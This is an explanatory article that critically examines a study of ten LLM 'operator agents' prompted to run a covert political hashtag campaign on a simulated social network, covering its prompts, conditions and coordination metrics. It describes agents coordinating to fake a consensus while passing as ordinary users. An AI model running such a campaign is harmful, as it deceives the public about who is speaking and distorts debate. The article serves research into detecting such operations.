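# The USC study of AI agents running an influence campaign on a simulated social network

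## Background: influence campaigns, bots and the study's claim

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, report an experiment on whether AI programs can run a political influence campaign on social media with nobody directing their posts. The researchers, from the University of Southern California (USC), the University of Naples Federico II and Northwestern University, built a small imitation of X, formerly Twitter, with 50 software accounts whose posts came from an AI text model. Ten of the accounts, the operator agents, had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a campaign hashtag. The other 40, the ordinary agents, played normal users; 20 of them shared the campaign's politics and 20 opposed it. The operator agents re-shared one another's posts and settled on similar messages, and they spread the hashtag among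 ordinary agents on both sides. They coordinated more closely when their instructions named their teammates, which increased coordination nearly as much as regular joint planning sessions did.

### Information operations

An information operation is an organized and usually covert effort to sway opinion on social media, often through accounts that hide who runs them. In *How foreign operations are manipulating social media to influence your views*, the computer scientist Filippo Menczer uses the term interchangeably with "influence campaign" and lists Russia, China, Iran and Israel among the states that have run them. Menczer includes pushing false stories among the aims, along with shifting opinion and changing behaviour, so a campaign need not contain any false statements. Misinformation is false content, whatever the motive of the person who shares it, while disinformation is false content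 spread in order to deceive. A network of fake accounts that all praise a candidate's real record would be an information operation with no disinformation in its posts, although the accounts would still deceive people about who is speaking.

Orlando and colleagues note that the tactics earlier research has found on real platforms are mostly simple. In synchronized posting, many accounts publish at nearly the same moment. In hashtag flooding, they repeat a hashtag until it dominates a discussion or climbs the platform's trending list. Members of a re-share ring re-share one another's posts so that each post looks popular. Some campaigns also aim batches of replies at influential accounts, so that anyone who reads the comments sees what looks like a crowd.

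All of this affects both users and the platform's recommendation software. A person who sees a post with hundreds of re-shares may think its view is common. The software ranks posts partly by the reactions they get, so the same re-shares also lead it to show the post to more people.

People ran the well-known Russian campaign around the 2016 US presidential election. In *How Twitter bots affected the US presidential campaign*, Ferrara, a USC computer scientist who later co-wrote the simulation study, recounts that a grand jury under the special counsel Robert Mueller charged 13 Russians with offences that included trying to sway the pre-election debate through social media accounts. He had also found that software controlled many of the accounts discussing the election online, on behalf of groups that stayed hidden. In past operations, according to Orlando and colleagues, human operators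 generally worked out the tactics by hand and then carried them out through a mix of human and automated accounts.

Jackson and Hendrix (2026) write in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that Russian influence operations now try to change what people talk about, and rarely what they believe. Their example is Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spread fabricated stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Researchers at Clemson University followed those stories through social media and into Google searches. If the aim is to change what people talk about, a hashtag that many accounts repeat is a kind of success even if nobody's opinion has changed. This matters for interpreting the USC experiment, which counted hashtags and did not measure beliefs.

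### Scripted bots and generative agents

A bot is an account run by software. In traditional bot campaigns, someone scripts each bot in advance to re-share everything from a certain account, answer certain posts with a certain hashtag, or publish sentences from a prepared list. Ballon (2026) explains in USC's announcement of the study, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, that scripted accounts repeat themselves, which helps investigators find them.

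A generative agent uses a large language model in place of a bot's script. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that has learned from huge amounts of text to write and respond to instructions. In the software that Orlando and colleagues used, each agent has a persona (an identity and a group affiliation), a memory of its past interactions, and a procedure for choosing its next action, such as posting, commenting, re-sharing or following. A person still writes the starting instructions, which for an operator agent contain the goal and the hashtag. The model then composes the posts.

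The model can also generate a reason for an action. One operator agent's logged reason for re-sharing a post was that the post "has already gained engagement from several teammates" and could reach a wider audience with another push. These explanations make the logs easy to follow, but they are also text generated by the model and may not describe what actually led to the action.

Luca Luceri, a USC computer scientist and co-author of the study, told Ballon that older bots amplify content "in a programmatic way, defined in advance by human operators", whereas generative agents can organize a campaign themselves and write material that appeals to particular groups. Their varied wording also makes them harder to detect. A researcher writing in Stuff (2026), a technology site, contrasts copy-and-paste bots with swarms of AI agents whose posts differ from one another and resemble normal conversation.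 In the USC experiment, however, the operator agents' posts were considerably more similar to one another in meaning than the ordinary agents' posts were.

### Agent-based simulation

An agent-based simulation is a computer program in which many separate actors respond to their own surroundings. At each time step, every actor receives some information and acts on it, which changes what the others receive at the next step. Researchers look for emergent behaviour, meaning group patterns that nobody wrote into any one actor's instructions. For example, simulated drivers who only keep their distance from the car ahead can produce traffic jams on a road with no obstructions. Older models gave each actor a few numerical rules. The USC study used generative agent-based modelling, in which a language model produces the actors' behaviour instead.

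A simulation lets researchers change one thing, such as whether the operator agents' instructions include their teammates' names, then rerun the whole campaign and compare the results. Doing this on a real platform would mean running an influence campaign on the public. If researchers instead studied campaigns run by others, they would seldom know for certain which accounts were involved.

A simulation can also reveal side effects that are hard to foresee. *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot* (Tangermann, 2025) describes a platform that Petter Törnberg and Maik Larooij of the University of Amsterdam filled with chatbots to test six remedies for echo chambers. None worked well. Showing posts in chronological order spread attention more evenly, but it also moved extreme posts to the top.

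Törnberg concedes that AI users bring biases and limitations of their own. The same difficulty applies to the USC platform, because the campaign's audience also consisted of language-model accounts, and no person read or answered any posts. Orlando and colleagues did base the ordinary agents' profiles on real Twitter users from a dataset about the 2020 US election, which gave the agents political leanings and some background.

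### From preprint to headline

The paper appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and was accepted by The Web Conference 2026, a leading academic meeting for internet research. Orlando and colleagues presented it as the first systematic study of how coordination emerges among generative agents in a simulated information operation. They also released their code and an interactive dashboard for replaying the runs.

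USC published its announcement on 11 March 2026. Ballon begins with an imagined scene two weeks before a close election, in which a wave of posts on X, Reddit and Facebook creates the false impression of a mass movement. He says that the candidate in the experiment is fictitious, and that the team later expanded the simulation to 500 agents and found consistent results. The October version covers only the 50-agent runs and lists their small scale as a limitation. The larger run addresses that limitation, but the announcement gives no figures for it.

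Two days later, The Washington Times (2026) published a report that its AI news desk had produced with the help of AI. All of its quotations from the researchers also appear in the USC announcement. The report states explicitly, however, that a person must still set the goal and assemble the team, and that the study does not suggest AI starts influence operations on its own.

The experiment was in the news again in September 2026, this time described as 10 bots with simple instructions. That month, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents on real platforms.

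### What the researchers said about the threat

Luceri said in the USC announcement that "this is not a future threat: It's already technically possible." He told Ballon that disinformation campaigns could soon be fully automated, faster and much harder to detect. Jinyi Ye, a USC doctoral student and the paper's co-first author with Gian Marco Orlando, warned that coordinated agents can fake a consensus, manipulate trending topics and spread a message faster, which could distort public debate around elections or crises. In Luceri's worst case, such attacks change what people believe and erode their trust in institutions. He sees public health, immigration and economic policy as possible targets too.

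The researchers also advised platforms to look less at individual posts and more at how accounts behave together. Luceri is not sure that companies will want to, because aggressive bot detection could reduce the number of active users, which their business depends on.

Luceri also cautioned that the study was only a simulation. That caution is consistent with the warning if "technically possible" refers to the coordination. The agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own machines. In the simulation, that was enough to make ten accounts act as a team. Whether such a team could change real people's minds is a separate question, on which specialists differ in emphasis. Schroeder, Cha and 20 colleagues, including Menczer, warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026) that advances in AI could make it possible to manipulate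 beliefs and behaviour across whole populations. DiResta accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

### Three claims and what the experiment tested

The shortest version of the story has three claims: that the bots needed no human involvement, that they persuaded other bots, and that they spread false information.

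Orlando and colleagues write that nobody guided the agents' choice of actions in any of the three conditions they compared, and that nobody gave the agents explicit guidelines for coordinating. People did choose the goal, the hashtag and the team members, and they wrote the prompts, which in two of the conditions also named each agent's teammates. The paper's appendix calls this addition "explicit instructions for coordination", which seems to conflict with the main text.

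The researchers worry about persuasion, but they measured hashtag adoption, defined as an ordinary agent's first post or re-share containing the campaign hashtag. They also counted the re-shares and comments that the operator agents' posts received. They state that adopting the hashtag need not mean endorsing the campaign. An ordinary agent that used the hashtag in a post attacking the candidate would still count as an adopter. The study did not compare any agent's opinion of the candidate before and after the campaign.

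The operator agents were assigned to promote a candidate and get a hashtag into wide use, and none of the paper's measures covers whether a post was true. Ballon's announcement nonetheless uses the word "disinformation" throughout, and The Washington Times wrote of "simulated disinformation campaigns". *Sleeper Social Bots* (Doshi, Novacic and colleagues, 2024), an earlier USC study with none of the same authors, did examine AI-driven accounts that pass as human and exist to spread disinformation.

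## How the simulation worked

How much the ten operator agents did on their own depends on the software they ran in and the wording of their prompts, the instructions a language model receives before it generates anything. Orlando and colleagues printed the prompts in the final version of the paper, released in April 2026. In the condition behind the study's best-known finding, the operator agents' prompts included orders to coordinate.

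### The accounts

The simulator came from earlier work in Naples. In *Agent-Based Modelling Meets Generative AI in Social Network Simulations*, Ferraro, Galli and colleagues (2024) built a platform on which each account imitates one real Twitter user. (Antonino Ferraro is a different person from USC's Emilio Ferrara.) They started with more than 12 million election tweets that 1.1 million users had posted between June and December 2020. After removing accounts that a bot-detection tool had flagged, they labelled 100 users, 73 as Republicans and 27 as Democrats. A language model then turned each user's tweets into a short profile of personality and political interests. One profile describes an outspoken and critical supporter of Joe Biden.

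The USC study used the same dataset and labels for its 40 ordinary agents. The rest of each ordinary agent's prompt is a short description of its role: it is a social media user discussing a certain topic, will see other users' posts, and can freely post, reply, re-share or keep silent at each step.

The operator agents also had personal profiles, though Orlando and colleagues do not explain where these came from. The operators' prompt describes each agent as "a state-sponsored operator involved in an orchestrated influence campaign". The stated objective is to promote the candidate and amplify the hashtag, which the prompt describes as standing for one of the campaign's policy priorities. The printed prompts contain no instruction to make false statements. They have blanks for the topic, the candidate's name and the hashtag.

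Only the operator agents had the hashtag at the start, so any ordinary agent that used it must have picked it up from the campaign, directly or through another account.

Every agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers also tried three smaller models (GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B), but agents running on these often struggled to produce campaign posts that fitted the context. The researchers acknowledge that using one model throughout has a drawback, because the campaigners and their audience of 40 agents shared the same habits of phrasing and reasoning.

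### One time step

Each run lasted 50 steps. At every step, an agent received a feed of up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half drawn at random from accounts it did not follow. That is a lot for a platform of 50 accounts, which would take two steps to produce 100 posts if each account posted once per step.

The random half also gave the campaign a guaranteed audience, which a new network of fake accounts on X lacks. One account in five belonged to an operator agent, so an ordinary agent that followed none of them would still keep seeing their posts.

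Real platforms can show a post to more strangers when users re-share it. Orlando and colleagues describe no such ranking by popularity, so a re-share in the simulation could only make a post look popular and perhaps carry it to the re-sharer's followers. The design made exposure easier to get than it is in reality, but it also removed one of the main rewards for coordinating.

In this software, the make-up of the feed has a large effect on how much agents re-share. Ferraro and colleagues ran their simulation once with feeds matched to each agent's preferences and three times with random feeds. Re-shares made up about 51% of agents' actions with matched feeds and about 8% with random ones. The USC study used a half-and-half mix throughout, so the overall amount of re-sharing in its results partly reflects that choice.

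Along with the feed, an agent received a record of its past activity and the reactions to its own posts. Orlando and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the details of the memory, but the appendix does not contain them. The nearest available description comes from members of the same team. Orlando, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Can Generative Agent-Based Modeling Replicate the Friendship Paradox in Social Media Simulations?*, extended the Naples simulator with a short-term memory that stored an agent's recent posts and the engagement each had received. To keep this memory from filling up, the software deleted items at random, with a probability of

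1 − (popularity + recency) / 2

A post that scored 0.9 for popularity and 0.7 for recency had a 20% chance of deletion, while one that scored 0.1 and 0.3 had an 80% chance. Posts with an engagement score above 0.5 moved into long-term memory.

If the USC study kept this arrangement, an agent's successful posts stayed in its memory and its unsuccessful ones dropped out. That would make any agent, whether or not it was running a campaign, more likely to repeat what had worked before. One operator agent's logged reason for a post was that a similar message had "already gained some engagement and support". Orlando and colleagues interpret such remarks as a light form of social learning, in which agents imitate what has worked for their peers, but the design of the memory may account for some of it.

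The agent then acted. In Ferraro and colleagues' version, the model produced a choice of action, a reason for it, and the content, such as the text of a new post. Their agents could only post, re-share or do nothing, whereas the USC agents could also comment, like posts and follow other accounts.

Once all the agents had acted, the software updated the engagement counts and the record of who followed whom, and the next step began. The USC paper does not explain how agents found accounts to follow. In the simulator that Orlando, Russo and colleagues describe, the software compared the meaning of an agent's posts with everyone else's and suggested the ten accounts whose posts were most similar. If the USC version still worked this way, the software would have helped connect the team. Ten accounts that all praise one candidate and use one hashtag will produce similar posts, so the software would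 keep suggesting them to one another even if no prompt had named any teammates.

One step took about an hour on a machine with two data-centre graphics processors, so a full run took about two days. The October 2025 preprint reported three runs for each condition, and the published version reports ten. More runs help because a language model's output varies from one run to the next. However, the hashtag rates and all nine of their standard deviations are identical in both versions, although the published caption refers to ten runs. Most of the coordination figures changed slightly. The hashtag rates therefore probably still come from the original three runs.

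### What each condition added

In the Common Goal condition, operator agents received only the basic prompt, which did not name their teammates. But its phrase "orchestrated influence campaign" implied that others were involved, and an agent could recognize likely allies by the hashtag, which nobody outside the team had at the start.

The Teammate Awareness condition added the names of the other operator agents, along with instructions to coordinate with them. Orlando and colleagues write in the main text that the three conditions differ only in the information available to the agents. But the prompt in their appendix includes the instruction "You must actively coordinate your activities with the following users" just before the list of names, and "Coordination is not optional" after it. The last sentence tells each agent to keep considering what its teammates are doing and how it can support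 them or build on their work.

Agents received the list of those who shared their goals together with an order to use it, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. This affects the finding that drew the most attention. According to the abstract, "simply revealing to agents which other agents share their goals" can produce nearly as much coordination as joint planning. The researchers did not test whether agents would have made much use of the list without the order, or whether the order alone might have led them to find one another through the hashtag.

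The USC researchers could have tested the names separately from the last sentence of the Teammate Awareness prompt without much difficulty. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* reports an experiment in which groups of agents played a simple guessing game without communicating. Some groups got a plain prompt, some got personas, and some got personas plus an instruction to "think about what other agents might do". The groups with the plain prompt showed little coordinated alignment, and the instruction changed how the agents worked together. That instruction closely resembles the sentence in the USC prompt. A guessing game is very different from a political campaign, but the result makes it plausible that the USC agents coordinated partly because of that sentence, and not just because of the names.

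The Collective Decision-Making condition kept the whole Teammate Awareness prompt, including its orders, and added a planning session every five steps. Each operator agent first received a report on the previous five steps, with its own results, the team's combined results and the recent interactions among teammates. It then had to give exactly three recommendations for the next five steps. A separate orchestrator agent, which never posted in public, collected the 30 recommendations, grouped matching ones and counted how many agents had made each. It sent the five most popular back to the team as the new plan, breaking ties by clarity and feasibility.

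In the printed prompts, agents submit proposals but have no step for responding to one another's, and the vote is a count made by the orchestrator. The abstract calls this "explicit deliberation and collective voting", which makes it sound more like a debate than it was.

The session prompt also included an instruction to the agents to focus on "message consistency, audience engagement, and collaborative campaign strategies". Orlando and colleagues report that the plans converged on five strategies that resemble those of real campaigns: boosting posts that are doing well, keeping the message unified, engaging receptive users, promoting one another's posts and using shared phrases. At least three of these restate the prompt, although The Washington Times wrote that the agents had "independently converged" on the five. Boosting successful posts was not in the prompt, but the agents had just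 received a report on which posts were successful.

### What "without human involvement" means here

The agents were autonomous in the sense that no person intervened after a run had started. The model wrote every post without human approval.

Before the simulation started, the researchers chose the goal, the hashtag and the team, and set the mix of content in the feed. In two of the three conditions, they also instructed the team members to work together. For the planning sessions, they set the timetable, the number of proposals and the rule for choosing among them.

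The main text's claim that agents received no "explicit coordination guidelines" is defensible only if "guidelines" means tactics, of which the agents had very few. No prompt included instructions for an operator agent to re-share a particular account, post at a particular moment or copy a teammate's wording. The researchers ordered the agents to coordinate and left the method to the model. Scripted bots need far more detailed instructions, so the simulation did differ from older campaigns.

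On any ordinary reading, the claim is wrong for two of the three conditions. Orlando and colleagues went further in the preprint's discussion, writing that Teammate Awareness agents had coordinated without "following explicit guidelines". They dropped that sentence from the published discussion but kept the similar one in their description of the conditions. By then The Washington Times had already reported that the agents coordinated without "receiving explicit instructions to do so".

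The Common Goal condition is a better test of whether coordination emerges unprompted, since its agents were not given their teammates' names or told to coordinate. Even there, 83% of the operator agents' re-shares were of posts by other operator agents. This may be because an agent instructed to amplify a hashtag will look for posts that contain it, and early in a run only its teammates are writing them. Ten accounts that each followed their own instructions could therefore end up re-sharing one another without planning anything together, though it would look like coordination to a platform's users.

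It is also unclear whether the language model or chance chose the agents' actions. Orlando and colleagues write in the main text that the agents "autonomously select actions", but in the preprint's appendix they write that chance "governed action selection". In that account, the software drew a random number and compared it with a threshold of 0.5, and the language model wrote the content. The published appendix mentions only that a "probabilistic threshold of 0.5" determines actions. A probabilistic rule also departs from the original simulator, since Ferraro and colleagues had stressed that no probabilistic process determined what their agents did.

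The random draw could have worked in at least two ways. It may have decided only whether an agent was active in a given step, leaving the model to choose what the agent did. The appendix heading, "Activation probabilities", fits this reading, and so does the 500-agent version, in which each agent had a fixed chance of acting at each step. Alternatively, the software may have made a separate draw for each type of action, so that chance decided whether an agent re-shared something and the model chose only the remaining details.

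The second reading would weaken the claim of autonomy but not refute it, because the logged reasons suggest that the model still picked which post to re-share. The study's main coordination measures concern which accounts the operator agents re-shared and how similar their posts were. A coin flip that worked the same way in all three conditions would not explain differences between those conditions. It would, however, undercut any claim that the agents chose to re-share rather than write something new.

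The prompts do not settle which reading is right. They let the agents choose freely among posting, replying, re-sharing and staying silent, but do not include liking or following, which the agents also did, so some other part of the software must have handled those. The answer should be in the researchers' code, which they have deposited in Zenodo, a public archive.

### Comparisons that the study lacks

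The three conditions are the strongest part of the design. The operator agents had the same goal, model and audience in each, so a difference in results between conditions probably comes from what the researchers added to the prompts and the schedule. Comparisons with anything outside the three conditions are much weaker.

The experiment had no group of scripted bots, so Ballon's contrast between the agents and older bots rests on general knowledge of how such bots behave. Ten crude scripts that re-shared every post by a teammate would get close to the maximum score on several of the coordination measures. A high score therefore does not show that generative agents are better than scripts at running campaigns. To test that, the researchers would have had to expose the same ordinary agents to both kinds of account and compare how many picked up the hashtag, or how easily a detection tool could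 find each team.

The study compares the operator agents with the ordinary agents in the same run, but the two groups differ in more than coordination. The ten operators share a single assignment, while the 40 ordinary agents come from two opposed political camps, so the operators' posts would be more uniform under almost any circumstances. Ten sincere supporters of the candidate, with no campaign instructions, would have been a fairer comparison, because real supporters also repeat slogans and re-share one another's posts.

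Language-model agents also tend to run out of new things to write. For this reason, Orlando, Russo and colleagues stopped a simulation once it had produced as many near-copies of earlier posts as there were agents. The USC simulations ran for a fixed 50 steps, so late repetition could have made the operator agents' posts more similar. The ordinary agents are useful for comparison because repetition would raise their similarity scores too.

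The platform also had no moderators and never suspended an account, and operator agents made up a larger share of its users than they would in a real operation. Orlando and colleagues added this limitation in the published version. They ask readers to treat the results as comparisons between the conditions, not as "direct estimates of real-world impact".

### The 500-agent runs

According to the published version, the larger simulation that USC had mentioned in its announcement had 100 operator agents and 400 ordinary agents and ran for 300 steps. To keep the computing manageable, the researchers gave each agent a 4% chance of acting at each step. That averages out to about 20 active agents per step and 12 turns per agent over the run.

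| Measure | What it captures | Common Goal | Teammate Awareness | Collective Decision-Making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Share of possible links between operator agents that exist | 0.028 | 0.044 | 0.048 |
| Clustering | How often an agent's contacts are also linked to one another | 0.064 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| Reciprocity | How often links go both ways | 0.043 | 0.065 | 0.072 |
| Content similarity | How close operator agents' posts are in meaning | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.898 |
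| Comment sentiment | How positive their comments to one another are | 0.730 | 0.740 | 0.739 |
| Co-retweet similarity | How far they re-share the same posts | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Cascade size | Posts in a cascade, meaning a post with all its re-shares and replies | 2.22 | 2.67 | 2.71 |
| Cascade depth | Longest chain of re-shares and replies | 0.683 | 0.784 | 0.780 |
| Cascade breadth | Most posts at any one level of a cascade | 1.42 | 1.59 | 1.62 |

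The densities in the large simulation are much lower than the 0.75 to 0.90 of the 50-agent runs, mostly because each operator agent had 99 teammates and only about 12 turns. If each turn created one link, the density could not go much above 0.12 even if every agent interacted only with its teammates. The differences between conditions are more informative. On every measure, both of the more structured conditions scored higher than Common Goal.

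Orlando and colleagues conclude that the larger simulation reproduces the same patterns, which seems fair for the network measures and the cascades. The tone of comments is an exception. It barely changed between conditions, whereas it had risen from 0.69 to 0.82 in the small runs. Teammate Awareness was also slightly ahead of Collective Decision-Making on three of the nine measures. But planning made a large difference to co-retweet similarity. Adding the names and the orders raised the score by 0.04, and adding the planning sessions raised it by another 0.08.

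The researchers report no repeat runs at this size and give no margins of error, so it is hard to tell whether these gaps are meaningful. A difference of 0.01 could easily be chance. They also do not explain where they got 400 ordinary profiles. Ferraro and colleagues had labelled only 100 users, although they had also trained a classifier that could have labelled more.

The results for the 500-agent simulation cover the network, the posts and the cascades. Their biggest gap is that they include no figures on how many ordinary agents adopted the campaign's hashtag or how quickly. All the evidence that the hashtag spread to the campaign's audience comes from the runs with 50 agents.

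## What the agents did: coordination and the spread of the hashtag

In the 50-agent runs, the operator agents mostly re-shared one another's posts, even when their prompts did not name their teammates. When the prompts named the teammates and told the operators to coordinate, nearly all of their re-shares were of one another's posts. Adding planning sessions had little further effect on whom the operators re-shared, but it led them to choose more of the same posts. The hashtag also appeared in more posts when the team was better organized, though the evidence for this is much weaker.

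Most of the coordination averages that Orlando and colleagues published are within 0.03 of those in the October 2025 preprint, which was based on fewer runs.

### Whom the operators re-shared

Other operators' posts made up 83% of the operators' re-shares in Common Goal, 96% in Teammate Awareness and 95% in Collective Decision-Making.

Picking accounts at random would give a much lower figure, with about 18% of an operator's re-shares going to its team, because nine of the 49 other accounts were teammates. Teammates' posts were slightly more likely to appear in operators' feeds, because half of each feed came from followed accounts and 27% of the operators' follows in Common Goal went to teammates. This raises the chance figure to about 23%, if every account posts equally often. It would be higher still if operators posted more than ordinary agents, but they would have had to post about 22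 times as often for random picking to reach 83%.

Most of the clustering therefore appeared under Common Goal, where no prompt named a teammate. Common Goal accounts for 65 of the 78 percentage points in the rise from 18% to 96%. The other 13 came from telling agents who their teammates were, the effect behind the study's best-known finding.

The same comparison applies to comments and follows, and to the ordinary agents. Each cell in the table lists the three conditions in order, from Common Goal to Collective Decision-Making.

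| Action | Operators' actions directed at teammates (chance: 18%) | Ordinary agents' actions directed at operators (chance: 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Re-shares | 83%, 96%, 95% | 25%, 31%, 32% |
| Comments | 47%, 64%, 73% | 14%, 15%, 13% |
| Follows | 27%, 35%, 35% | 17%, 17%, 18% |

The right-hand column shows weaker results for the campaign. Compared with what chance would predict, ordinary agents re-shared operators' posts somewhat more, but commented on them and followed their authors less. Half the audience opposed the campaign's politics, which may be part of the reason. Campaign posts may also be easy to re-share while giving readers little to reply to.

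### How tightly the team was linked

The researchers also drew a network of the ten operators, in which one agent has a tie to another if it re-shared or commented on the other's posts. Each agent could have ties to nine others, so 90 ties were possible. The share of these that existed, called the density, was 0.75 in Common Goal (about 68 ties), 0.90 in Teammate Awareness (about 81) and 0.87 in Collective Decision-Making (about 78).

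A single re-share in 50 steps creates a tie, and each operator had only nine teammates to form ties with. Density is therefore a poor way to compare operators with ordinary agents, who each had 39 fellow ordinary agents. The ordinary agents' density was lower, between 0.45 and 0.47, but at 0.47 a typical ordinary agent had ties to about 18 others, while a typical operator in Common Goal had ties to about seven teammates. Density works well enough for comparing the same ten operators across conditions.

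The clustering coefficients were 0.87, 0.95 and 0.96, but they add little information here. When nearly everyone in a group is tied to everyone else, nearly any two of an agent's contacts will also be tied to each other.

The paper reports reciprocity, the share of ties that go both ways, as 0.56, 0.70 and 0.65 in the three conditions, but these figures do not fit the densities. In the condition with 0.70, 81 of 90 possible ties exist. Each of the nine missing ties can leave at most one other tie unreturned, so at least 72 of the 81, or 89%, would have to be mutual. The figures for the other two conditions are inconsistent in the same way.

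One explanation is that the researchers calculated density by counting how many of the 45 pairs of agents had a tie in either direction. The number of one-way ties would then be nearer 47, 62 and 58. Another is that they included agents' reactions to their own posts. If the first explanation is right, the team was less tightly linked than the densities suggest, but Common Goal still comes last and the other two conditions are still close together.

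### What the operators posted and re-shared

To measure how alike the operators' posts were, Orlando and colleagues used a language model that converts each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They compared the lists for every pair of original posts. A score near 1 means the two posts have almost the same meaning, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. The operators' average score was 0.86 in Common Goal, 0.87 in Teammate Awareness and 0.91 in Collective Decision-Making, while the ordinary agents' average stayed between 0.61 and 0.64.

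The large gap between operators and ordinary agents is expected, since the ten operators shared a single assignment. The small differences between the conditions are better evidence about coordination, and the names and orders added only 0.01.

The researchers calculated co-retweet similarity by comparing the posts that each agent had re-shared, whoever wrote them, and giving more weight to posts that few others had re-shared. Two agents who each re-shared ten equally weighted posts, with three in common, would score 0.30. Operators averaged 0.27, 0.30 and 0.35 across the three conditions, while ordinary agents averaged 0.11 in each.

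The tone of the operators' comments to one another followed a different pattern. A program that rates how positive a text is gave them average scores of 0.69, 0.80 and 0.82, compared with 0.64 or 0.65 for ordinary agents' comments. Nearly all of the increase in the operators' scores came with the names and orders.

The claim that knowing one's teammates produces nearly as much coordination as joint planning holds for some measures but not others. Teammate Awareness accounted for all of the gain in density and in re-shares going to the team, and about 85% of the gain in positive comments. But it accounted for only 0.03 of the 0.08 rise in co-retweet similarity and 0.01 of the 0.05 rise in text similarity. The names and orders mostly changed whom the operators interacted with and how warmly, while planning had more effect on which posts they pushed.

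In the 500-agent simulation, planning again accounted for most of the gain in co-retweet similarity, but it did not raise text similarity.

### The plans and the reasons

The team's plans converged on five strategies, and some of the proposals behind them were quite specific. One was to pair an agent that posted often with another whose style was more engaging. Another was to have each member cover a different aspect of the story in rotation, which would keep the message consistent but not repetitive.

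The agents' later behavior was consistent with some of this advice. Boosting successful posts should lead the operators to re-share more of the same material, and co-retweet similarity did rise. Their posts were also more similar in wording, as would be expected if they used shared phrases. Topic rotation is harder to find in the data, since the operators' posts were most alike in the condition where they had planned to vary them.

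The operators followed their own advice on outsiders least closely. One suggested that the team "seek out and respond to posts from non-group users", and the team agreed. Yet the share of operators' comments that went to ordinary agents was 53% in Common Goal, 36% in Teammate Awareness and 27% with planning. Their re-shares of ordinary agents' posts fell from 17% to 5% of the total. Because these figures are proportions, the number of comments to outsiders could have held steady if the operators commented more overall.

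The agents' logged reasons for re-sharing mostly concern a post's popularity or the agent's teammates. The preprint quotes one operator that wrote that a post "strongly supports my teammate's message" and that re-sharing it would show solidarity. The prompt uses similar language.

Orlando and colleagues chose these examples from the logs and do not report how common each kind of reason was. They also looked only at the two conditions in which the prompts named teammates. Logs from the Common Goal condition would have been more useful, because operators there were not told who their teammates were or instructed to coordinate, yet still gave 83% of their re-shares to the team. The reasons they gave might have shown whether they had guessed that certain accounts were allies or had looked for the hashtag.

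### How many posts carried the hashtag

The hashtag appeared in 42% of original posts in Common Goal, 47% in Teammate Awareness and 54% in Collective Decision-Making. In the same order, it appeared in 40%, 44% and 47% of re-shares and in 20%, 20% and 23% of comments.

The caption describes these as rates "for all posted tweets", which would include posts by the operators, whose assignment was to use the hashtag, even though the researchers present the rates under the question of how ordinary agents respond. If every account posted equally often and every operator post carried the hashtag, the operators would supply 20 of the 42 percentage points in Common Goal, and the rate among ordinary agents' posts would be about 28%. In Collective Decision-Making, it would be a little over 42%. If operators posted twice as often as ordinary agents, the two rates would drop to 13% and 31%.

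Even the lowest of these figures shows real spread, because the ordinary agents started at zero. The significance of that spread depends on how readily these agents pick up any hashtag. A language model tends to continue in the style of the text in front of it, and the ordinary agents' feeds were full of posts with this hashtag. Orlando and colleagues did not test how far a neutral hashtag would spread from a few unconnected accounts, so there is no baseline for ordinary copying.

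In Common Goal, 83% of the operators' re-shares were of teammates' posts. Whether the hashtag can explain this also depends on how often each group posted. If all accounts posted equally often, ordinary agents would have written more than half of the posts with the hashtag. An operator choosing at random among those posts would have picked a teammate's only about 45% of the time, so the hashtag could not explain the 83%. If operators posted a little more than twice as often as everyone else, the hashtag could explain nearly all of it. Counting each group's posts in the logs would show which is right, but the paper does not report those counts.

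### When ordinary agents adopted it

In all three conditions, more of the sympathetic agents than the opponents adopted the hashtag, out of 20 in each group, and they adopted it sooner. The sympathetic agents were faster in the two conditions with named teammates. The preprint noted that the opponents' adoption curve was steepest with planning sessions and suggested that coordination had helped the campaign reach beyond its base, but the published version leaves this out.

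Orlando and colleagues then measured how long each agent took to adopt the hashtag after first interacting with an operator, and how many times it had encountered the hashtag by then. They found no statistically significant difference between the conditions on either measure. This seems to contradict the abstract, where they describe adoption as faster when the team is more organized. Both can be true if better coordination brought ordinary agents into contact with the campaign earlier in the run without making them respond any faster after contact.

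For sympathetic agents, the most common delay between first interacting with an operator and adopting the hashtag was close to zero. This is largely a result of how interaction and adoption are defined. Re-sharing an operator's post counts as an interaction, and if the post contains the hashtag, the re-share also counts as adoption. An agent can therefore adopt the hashtag on first contact without ever writing it.

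The preprint reports that "over 80%" of sympathetic agents adopted the hashtag after exposure to only ten operator posts. Taken literally, that means more than 16 of the 20 sympathetic agents. But the figure comes from a cumulative distribution of how many exposures agents had before they first adopted the hashtag, and such a curve would normally leave out agents that never did. If this one does, the 80% is a share of the adopters. For example, if 12 of the 20 sympathetic agents had adopted the hashtag, 80% would be about ten agents, or half the group.

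The "ten posts" part is also doubtful. The preprint counted an operator's post with the hashtag only if the agent had re-shared or commented on it, or if it reached the agent's feed after the agent followed an operator. It left out posts recommended from accounts the agent did not follow, so the researchers call their count a lower bound. The omission is large in this simulation, because up to 50 posts in every feed came from unfollowed accounts. If all accounts posted equally, about ten of those 50 would be by operators for an agent that followed none of them. That agent could see ten campaign posts in a single step, and none would be counted. The published version describes a broader count that includes recommended posts, and it omits the 80% figure.

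### Reactions to the operators' posts

Ordinary agents re-shared each operator post an average of 0.75 times in Common Goal, 1.02 times in Teammate Awareness and 1.19 times in Collective Decision-Making. The increase from the least to the most organized condition is almost 60%, although Orlando and colleagues call it modest. Comments from ordinary agents stayed about the same, at 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33 per post.

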